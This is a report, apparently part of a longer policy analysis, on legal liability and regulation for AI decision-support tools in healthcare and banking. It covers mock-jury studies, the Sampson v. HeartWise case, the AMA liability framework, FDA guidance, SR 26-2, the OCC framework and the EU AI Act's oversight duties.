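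| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that when an AI recommends nonstandard care, people judge accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. The table suggests this is because people give doctors credit both for following the AI and for following normal practice, and a doctor in this situation can do only one. Among the Americans, agreement with the AI raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points whatever the AI recommended.

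Laypeople in both countries still rated the standard dose as significantly less reasonable when the AI had recommended something else. Tacconelli and colleagues also used a generous test of equality, treating ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. The largest gap among the Americans, between accepting and rejecting standard advice, was about 0.44 of a standard deviation, which is below that threshold.

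Their American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies used the same story about the same cancer. The new data also date from 2023 and 2024, before many people had much experience of AI.

Every average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale, but most participants in Bernstein's study found against the radiologist who overruled a correct AI. Doctors may therefore face less legal risk over a disputed dose than over a visible bleed, though the two studies asked different questions.

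The participants in these studies read a short story online and answered a question, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The effects could easily be larger or smaller in a courtroom, although a hospital's lawyers may still use such results when deciding whether to settle. The radiology studies also had only one defendant, so they cannot show how jurors would divide the blame among a doctor, a hospital and a software company.

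### A death after a normal screening report

One real lawsuit did involve all three. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, to find out whether he had inherited the congenital heart defect that had killed his father. The clinic licensed a screening programme from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. The software labelled Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements normal. His mother said that a nurse practitioner then told him he was healthy. He died that October of a congenital heart condition.

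Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The trial court dismissed all her claims. In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, published on Justia.

| Claim | Result in the Supreme Court |
|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissal stands |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Returns to the trial court |
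| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Returns to the trial court |
| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissal stands |

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer, HeartWise, was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence did give the clinic the final say over patient care, and the court agreed that interpreting scans and making diagnoses were the doctors' responsibility. But the court also noted that the widow had not accused HeartWise of entering data wrongly or using inaccurate rules, and had no evidence of either, so a similar licence might not protect a company whose software had mislabelled a result.

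The licence also did not defeat the fraud claim, which concerned HeartWise's advertising. The court decided that a reasonable person could conclude that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. One judge disagreed, pointing out that Sampson's intake form named only his sister as the person who had told him about the clinic. The claim still had to go before the trial court, so whether HeartWise committed fraud remained undecided. Under this decision, a company can disclaim medical decisions in its contract and still face a lawsuit over what it told patients.

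The negligence claims against the doctors survived because the doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. The Supreme Court therefore did not decide whether the doctors had been careless.

The widow's own cardiology expert testified that the programme was built for people in their 50s and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it. The expert blamed the clinic, not HeartWise. One of the doctors also testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, although the licence relied on a doctor's judgement.

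HeartWise's software seems to have applied fixed rules instead of learning from data, and the case binds only courts in Alabama. But a company that sells a newer AI could divide responsibility the same way, and a hospital that signs such a contract should make sure someone is doing the part assigned to its doctors.

### Indemnity clauses

A hospital that loses or settles a lawsuit may try to recover the money from its supplier. Whether it succeeds often depends on an indemnity clause, in which one party to a contract promises to cover certain losses of the other.

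A case that did not involve AI shows how such a clause can fail. According to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the hospital Mobile Infirmary paid Quest Diagnostics to run its laboratory. A patient died after a Quest employee allegedly cancelled blood tests that a doctor had ordered. The patient's widow sued the hospital but not Quest. The hospital settled and then asked Quest to reimburse it under their contract. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled for Quest because the contract did not clearly require either company to pay a share when both were partly at fault.

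Fault is usually shared when people use decision support, because harm often requires both a wrong recommendation and a person who accepts it. A contract clause that covers only harm caused entirely by the software would therefore seldom help. A better clause would set out how to divide the loss. For example, if an arbitrator found the vendor 40% responsible for a $1 million settlement, the vendor would owe the hospital $400,000.

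Indemnification clauses can also make the hospital cover the vendor's losses. The American Medical Association (AMA) criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses in its October 2026 liability framework, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

The AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework's main argument is that physicians should not have to prevent AI tools from harming patients when they do not control how others build and install the tools.

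In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation responsible for the product's harmful errors.

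Researchers at Johns Hopkins argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the doctor as controlling the technology. They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems' performance, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a system whose workings they cannot see. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants American regulators to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Radiologists are divided over who should take legal responsibility for harm from AI. In a European survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take it, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

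The AMA's argument is strongest when the doctor could not have detected the error. In one of its examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor has no way to verify. Making the doctor pay for that mistake would not prevent the next one, but the vendor or hospital could fix the data feed. The argument is much weaker when the doctor could have caught the error, as with a brain bleed that is visible on the scan.

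A broad shield could also make doctors less careful, since in Lijo's model people have less reason to check when they bear less of the loss from an error. A shield that covered only errors a competent doctor could not reasonably have caught would mostly avoid this problem, though courts would then have to decide which errors those were.

Much would also depend on how the law defines "as intended". According to the cardiologist, Sampson's clinic used HeartWise's programme on a man decades younger than the people it was built for. The AMA's proposal might not protect a doctor in that position. But if the company's brochure never mentioned an age range, the doctor could reasonably ask how anyone was supposed to know. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the intended use is the one the developer tested, the one it advertised or the one the hospital described to its staff.

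### Financial firms that answered for faulty models

Some of the best-known cases in finance were about concealing a fault rather than the fault itself. In 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the investment manager AXA Rosenberg with hiding a coding error in the model it used to manage clients' money. The firm agreed to repay clients $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Its co-founder Barr Rosenberg later paid $2.5 million and accepted a ban from the industry.

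In 2018, four Transamerica companies agreed to pay about $97 million after the SEC found that they had sold funds based on faulty models. An inexperienced junior analyst had built them, and the companies had not confirmed that the models worked. The SEC also penalised two former executives, but not the analyst.

These outcomes differ sharply from the mock juries' treatment of radiologists. The SEC pursued the companies and people with authority over the models rather than the most junior person who worked on them. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC was enforcing duties to investors, while the mock jurors had only a radiologist to blame. Both cases also involved older quantitative models, not text written by AI.

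### What a record has to show

Many of these disputes turn on facts that someone could have recorded at the time. A useful log of decisions made with AI would include the following:

| Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, with its settings | Whether it was the tool the organisation had tested |
| Inputs, as the model received them | Whether missing or wrong data caused the error |
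| Advice and warnings on the screen, with the time | Whether the user saw them before deciding |
| User's own opinion, if they formed one first | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| User's action | Whether they accepted, changed or rejected the advice |
| User's reason | Whether they had good grounds at the time |

The log needs to record what appeared on the user's screen as well as the fact that the software produced an alert. It is unclear, for instance, whether the clinician at Penda saw the red alerts about the infant with low oxygen levels, and a record of the screen could have settled that. The log also needs to store the inputs, because a patient's chart may have changed by the time a lawyer reads it. With a language model, it must store the exact answer too, since asking the same question again may produce a different one.

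The time of each entry in the record matters most when a radiologist reads a scan before and after seeing the AI's result. Unless the system saved the first opinion before showing that result, a jury would have only the radiologist's testimony that the opinion came first. For an analyst, the equivalent record would show the AI's draft, the page of the filing the analyst checked for each figure, and any corrections.

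The user's reason for overriding the AI is the hardest entry to collect. A note such as "bright area is calcification, unchanged since last year's scan" shows a court that the radiologist considered the flag and had an explanation, which "disagree" does not. Writing such a note takes perhaps 20 seconds, which is reasonable for an occasional override but not for hundreds a day. A hospital could require a reason only when a doctor dismisses a serious warning. It should avoid a menu of stock reasons, since busy staff will tend to choose the first one.

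*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. If they don't also record why the radiologist dismissed a finding, they preserve the evidence that did the most damage in the mock trials without the best answer to it. Deleting the AI findings as well would protect the radiologist only by hiding what happened from the patient.

A complete log would also let a hospital count the correct overrides. If a radiologist had dismissed 200 flags in a year and follow-up showed that 195 of them were false alarms, jurors could weigh the mistake at issue in the case against the other 199 decisions.

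## Written rules on human review, staff competence and new uses

Regulators try to decide in advance what a professional should be able to do with an AI's advice, which a log of the professional's actions can't establish. They address most of this in three texts issued or amended in 2026: guidance on clinical software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), guidance on models from the US banking agencies, and the European Union's AI Act.

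| | What the user should be able to do | Who has to ensure it | What happens when the use changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Review the basis of a recommendation independently | The developer, if it wants to avoid regulation of the software as a medical device | The software may become a device |
| US bank guidance | Understand the model's limitations, while separate experts challenge the model | The bank | The bank considers further analysis |
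| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | The provider through design, and the organisation using it through staffing | Whoever changes the purpose may take on the provider's duties |

Only the AI Act imposes legal duties of its own, and most of the relevant ones do not yet apply. The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets a statute, and the bank guidance describes good practice.

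### Clinical software that is not a device

In 2016 Congress excluded decision support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that remains within the definition is subject to FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026, version of 29 January) explains which software the agency considers a device.

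| Criterion | Where the line falls |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | One blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is not |
| It works with medical information about a patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines | A radiologist's written report counts as medical information |
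| It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement | A ranked list of arthritis treatments is acceptable, but advice addressed to patients is not |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it | A list of treatments for depression fails if the user can't see the full studies behind it |

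The last criterion is the one that depends on human review. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data used and the results of clinical studies
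- facts about the individual patient that bear on the advice, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected

The first three are much like the one-page statement of tested uses that would have helped hospitals with Epic's sepsis model. The fourth has to appear with each recommendation. Developers can use another approach if it also lets the professional review the basis of the advice.

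One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding this can be. A developer trained a tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The label states the tool's purpose, users and patients. The FDA would still treat the tool as a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

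A developer could supply all of that and still have users who rarely catch errors. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, and in many of the experiments clinicians missed errors even when shown an explanation. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no target for how many wrong recommendations users should reject. It also does not explain how a developer should show that the model used the listed variables, which is the hardest part to establish for a language model that writes its own reasons.

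### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not accept that a professional can review the basis of advice in an emergency, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the review criterion however much information it displays. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and raises an alarm, which seems to describe alerts like those from Epic's model.

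The law firm Covington points out in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has never defined "time critical". The 2026 revision moved the limit from the criterion about recommendations to the one about review, but left the overall approach unchanged. Developers have to work out the boundary from pairs of examples:

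| Falls outside the FDA's focus | Remains a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

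These pairs also show that a new use can change a tool's legal position even when its code stays almost the same. But the examples in each pair are far apart, so a developer whose tool predicts deterioration over the next week cannot tell from them how it would be classified. In another example, the FDA adds to the uncertainty by counting a prediction of hospitalisation for heart failure as time-critical without giving a time horizon.

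The exclusion is sensible, but people also run short of time for reasons other than urgency. Penda's clinicians mostly saw patients who were not in immediate danger, and many still left alerts unresolved. A doctor with two minutes for each of 30 routine files is in much the same position as one with two minutes in an emergency. The FDA's approach can't easily deal with this, because workload depends on the hospital and the guidance is addressed to developers. A hospital that buys software outside the device rules should ask whether its staff will have time for the review those rules depend on.

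### Leniency for single recommendations

Software that gives one specific instruction instead of options fails the criterion about supporting judgement. In 2026 the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, a tool could recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, provided that a professional considers the recommendation before acting.

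There is a good case for not requiring developers to offer several options. They might add poor ones to comply, and the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists showed that a longer list does not necessarily make people think harder.

The weak point is deciding when only one option is appropriate. In another of the FDA's examples, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software itself has to determine this for each patient, so an overconfident model will present one diagnosis when it should present several. A developer that wants to rely on the leniency should be able to show how often the software left out the correct diagnosis. The FDA could also withdraw the leniency without a change in the statute, because it is a statement of what the agency intends to do.

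### Effective challenge in banks

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how American banks manage model risk. The new guidance, SR 26-2, appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

It keeps effective challenge, which is critical review of a model by experts with the independence and standing to get the model changed. It applies this review from development through ongoing monitoring. JPMorgan's risk staff seem to have lacked both independence and standing in 2012.

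The challenge applies mainly to the model rather than to each of its outputs. A validation team can compare thousands of predicted defaults with what borrowers later did, which no loan officer can do from one application. That is an advantage over relying on catching errors case by case. But a validation team will not notice a misplaced decimal point in an applicant's income. The person using the model might, but the agencies expect much less of that person. Users benefit from understanding a model's limitations and from supplementing its output with other information, but SR 26-2 sets out no training or test of competence for them.

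The agencies recognise that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice "involves considering additional analysis" of the new use and its limitations, along with a review of existing controls. Suppose a bank built a model to predict credit card defaults and wants to use it for loans to small shops. The analysis would test whether the card data help predict defaults by shop owners, and the review might lower the amount an officer can approve based on the score. The word "considering" is weak, however, because a bank could think about the analysis, decide against it and still argue that it had followed the guidance.

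Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions for urgent business needs. A bank that uses a model before validating it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected and apply controls, such as limits on the model's use. JPMorgan's hurried change to its value-at-risk model shows why those conditions matter. Staff ran the calculation on spreadsheets, but SR 26-2 would probably still cover it, because the agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic but not statistical estimates made in a spreadsheet.

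The agencies expect a bank to validate a model even if it bought the model from a vendor. They accept that the vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but they expect the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and performance, then compare the model's output with actual outcomes.

### The limits of SR 26-2

Three limits greatly reduce what the guidance can do about AI advice.

The first is that it is not binding. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for skipping effective challenge, but could if the omission led to an unsafe practice. How much this differs from the old system will depend on examiners. An opinion article, American Banker's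 *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the US Government Accountability Office judged SR 11-7 to be a rule, despite its being labelled guidance, and predicts that examiners will keep asking questions.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models or with activities outside traditional community banking.

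Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing answers, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is the most important limit for current tools. A neural network that scores loan applications is covered, but a language model that drafts the credit memo about the same applicant is not, even if the memo influences the decision more. The agencies leave the choice of controls for excluded tools to the bank's own risk management.

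American Banker agrees with removing a framework that did not fit language models, but objects to removing it without a replacement. The objection is strong because the agencies dropped the rules only for the models whose errors are hardest to count. But applying rules written for fixed statistical models to language models could have led banks to produce validation reports that were out of date after the vendor's next update.

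The agencies planned to gather evidence on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, before going further. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they would issue a request for information "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

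### What bank examiners may ask about generative AI

The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title comes from a recent executive order that uses the term for what the government previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC reports that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

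The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the framework's components in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before a bank deploys a system, and again after a material change, it may document what the system is and is not for, who may use it, what data it can reach and when a person must review its work. The bank may also name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. If banks did this for every new use, they would avoid many of the failures that happen when a tool moves to a new setting.

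The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, as when a loan officer approves each AI-drafted memo. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene, as when a fraud manager watches a system block cards and can switch it off. The choice may depend on how serious and reversible a mistake would be, how independently the system acts and how many cases it handles.

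The OCC also suggests classifying risk by consequences instead of technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That is right about payments, but banks could take it to mean that all drafting is low-risk. The consultants at BCG were only drafting advice when GPT-4 led many of them to recommend the wrong brand. A draft that a credit committee will approve without opening the file should count as part of the lending decision.

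Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new regulatory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Examiners can still ask about it. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks detailed questions in routine examinations about AI governance, vendors and ways to shut systems down. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state supervisors has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so a bank far below the $30 billion threshold may still have to explain how it controls a chatbot, even though no binding standard defines a good answer.

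### The EU's softer duty on AI literacy

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them at work. Article 4 applies to both and covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. In its original form, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

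The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote that duty with effect from 27 July. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU justified the change by saying that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and was an extra burden, particularly for smaller businesses.

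A hospital could now offer a course without checking whether anyone learned from it. The loss is smaller than it seems, though, because there is little evidence about what level of literacy is sufficient. Twenty hours of training did not stop the doctors in Lahore from following planted errors, and a regulator could not have learned this from a certificate of completion.

The amended article still requires organisations to take account of their staff's knowledge and experience, the context in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. Giving radiologists and receptionists the same short training video would therefore be hard to defend. The European Commission must also publish practical examples of compliance. It would help if some examples showed organisations measuring whether staff accept the system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice.

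### Oversight of high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the Act has a stronger requirement that the 2026 amendments left alone. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it is behaving unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
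- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure that input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

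This is the clearest of the three texts on who must ensure that staff are competent. A bank cannot meet the duty by assigning oversight of a credit model to a junior employee who lacks the authority to reject its advice. "Support" seems to include time, although the Act does not mention caseloads. The list of abilities is less satisfactory on overreliance, because people can remain aware of automation bias and still show it. An organisation should therefore look at how its staff behave as well as what they know.

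The amendments postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by product laws, including medical devices that need an outside assessment.

If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties start only when its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption makes the transition easier, but a design change is the wrong trigger because an unchanged tool can fail when its setting changes. For example, a private lender could keep using an unchanged credit model after December 2027, and these duties would never apply, even if the lender's customers changed.

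For medical devices, the Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so hospitals' duty to assign competent people should still apply.

### Which financial uses are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. Investment research is not on the list.

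The list of high-risk uses is based on people's rights and their access to essential services, not on the size of a possible loss. A tool that helps refuse someone a €2,000 loan is high-risk, but one that helps a bank refuse a company €2 million generally is not, because the listed use concerns natural persons. A tool that puts a wrong revenue figure into a research note read by a thousand investors is generally not high-risk either. Other financial law and the general duty on AI literacy still apply to those uses, but Articles 14 and 26 do not.

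The rules also exempt listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a preparatory task, but never systems that profile individuals. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see it.

### Taking on the provider's duties

Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the legal duties of a provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. These duties include managing risks, preparing technical documentation and designing for human oversight. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that specific system under the Act.

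The 2026 amendments set out in more detail what the original provider must still do for the new one. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. National authorities can now fine providers that do not cooperate. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

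Many vendors will probably include such a sentence in their terms. A bank that repurposes their product would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them. In effect, the bank would have to negotiate for that information before buying or choose another product. That may be reasonable, since a vendor that has never studied lending cannot say much about how its product fails there.

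Using an AI system on a new population may not count as a change of purpose. If a hospital moves a sepsis model from general wards to a cancer ward, the model still predicts sepsis. Unless the provider's instructions exclude cancer patients, the hospital remains a deployer. The safeguards are then its duties to monitor the system and to use representative data.

### Named managers and supervisors

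The EU's duties fall mainly on organisations, while British financial regulation also holds individual managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators must approve people before they take the most senior roles at a bank, and a written statement sets out what each of them is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

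The regime divides responsibility by business area, so the manager in charge of lending is responsible for a lending model, no matter who built it. This gives someone with the authority to withdraw the tool a personal reason to find out how it performs. For an AI tool, reasonable steps might include testing it on the bank's own customers, reading reports on overrides and acting on them. A manager might instead collect signed forms from loan officers, which would do more to protect the manager than the borrowers.

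American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients, have a similar chain of supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, requires each firm to have written procedures and to assign its registered staff to qualified supervisors. The firm's supervisory system must be reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. In 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

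A Securities and Exchange Commission regulation also requires research analysts to certify that the views in a report accurately reflect their personal views. An analyst who publishes an AI's draft therefore cannot later attribute the recommendation to the software. But the certification concerns opinions, and an analyst could sincerely hold a view based on a wrong figure. Catching that error depends on the analyst's checking and the firm's supervision.

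### One summariser in a hospital and a bank

Suppose a company sells a language model that condenses an 80-page patient record into one page for a hospital doctor. The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among functions that can escape device regulation, provided that the software meets all four criteria. Small additions would change the position:

| What the hospital's version does | Likely position under the FDA's guidance |
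|---|---|
| Summarises notes, laboratory results and written reports | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
| Adds one diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings | Leniency, if no other diagnosis is clinically appropriate |
| Reads the scan itself and describes what it shows | Device |
| Warns that the patient may be developing sepsis | Device |

The review criterion does not fit this product well. Suppose page 61 of the record mentions a severe reaction to penicillin and the summary leaves it out. A link beside each sentence would let the doctor verify everything in the summary, but not see what is missing. A warning about missing input data would not help either, because the data were in the record. The doctor could find the omission only by reading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the model omits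 important facts, which it can learn only by testing the model on the hospital's own records.

A bank then licenses the same product to summarise loan files. Page 61 of one file now mentions that the applicant has guaranteed a brother's debts, and the summary leaves it out. The error is of the same kind, but the rules are almost entirely different:

| Bank's use | American rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
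| Summary of an individual's loan application | Outside SR 26-2; OCC examiners may use their new framework | Probably high-risk from 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for preparatory tasks applies |
| Summary of a company's loan application | The same | Not on the high-risk list |
| Summary of company filings for a research note | Supervision under FINRA's rules, if a broker-dealer publishes the note | Not on the high-risk list |

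In the United States, SR 26-2 advises banks to consider more analysis before using a model for a new purpose, but it doesn't cover generative models like this one. The OCC's framework would encourage a national bank to document the new use and name its owner. Existing law still applies. For instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, and a lender that relied on a faulty summary could easily give the wrong reasons.

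In the EU, the answer depends on what the summary does. Condensing payslips and bank statements for an officer who will assess them looks like a preparatory task, but describing the applicant as a reliable payer looks like an evaluation of the person. It is probably also profiling, which rules out the exemption. If the vendor sold the product only for hospitals, the bank would become its provider by adapting it to judge borrowers. If the hospital version was already high-risk, the adaptation would probably count as a substantial modification, which would also make the bank the provider.

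One employee could cross that line by typing a question. A loan officer who asks the summariser whether an applicant seems trustworthy is using it to evaluate creditworthiness, regardless of the bank's policy. The bank could block such questions, or at least look for them in its logs, and it should tell staff why the wording matters. In Britain, the senior manager responsible for lending would have good reason to insist on these measures.

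The most useful test for the bank would be to take 200 old loan files, ask experienced officers to mark every fact that might have changed the decision, and count how many of the model's summaries omit such a fact. None of the American texts requires this. If no summary omitted one, the bank could be 95% confident that the true rate of such omissions was below about 1.5% of files. The bank would need its own test even if the hospital had good results, because a model that reliably includes allergies may still omit loan guarantees.
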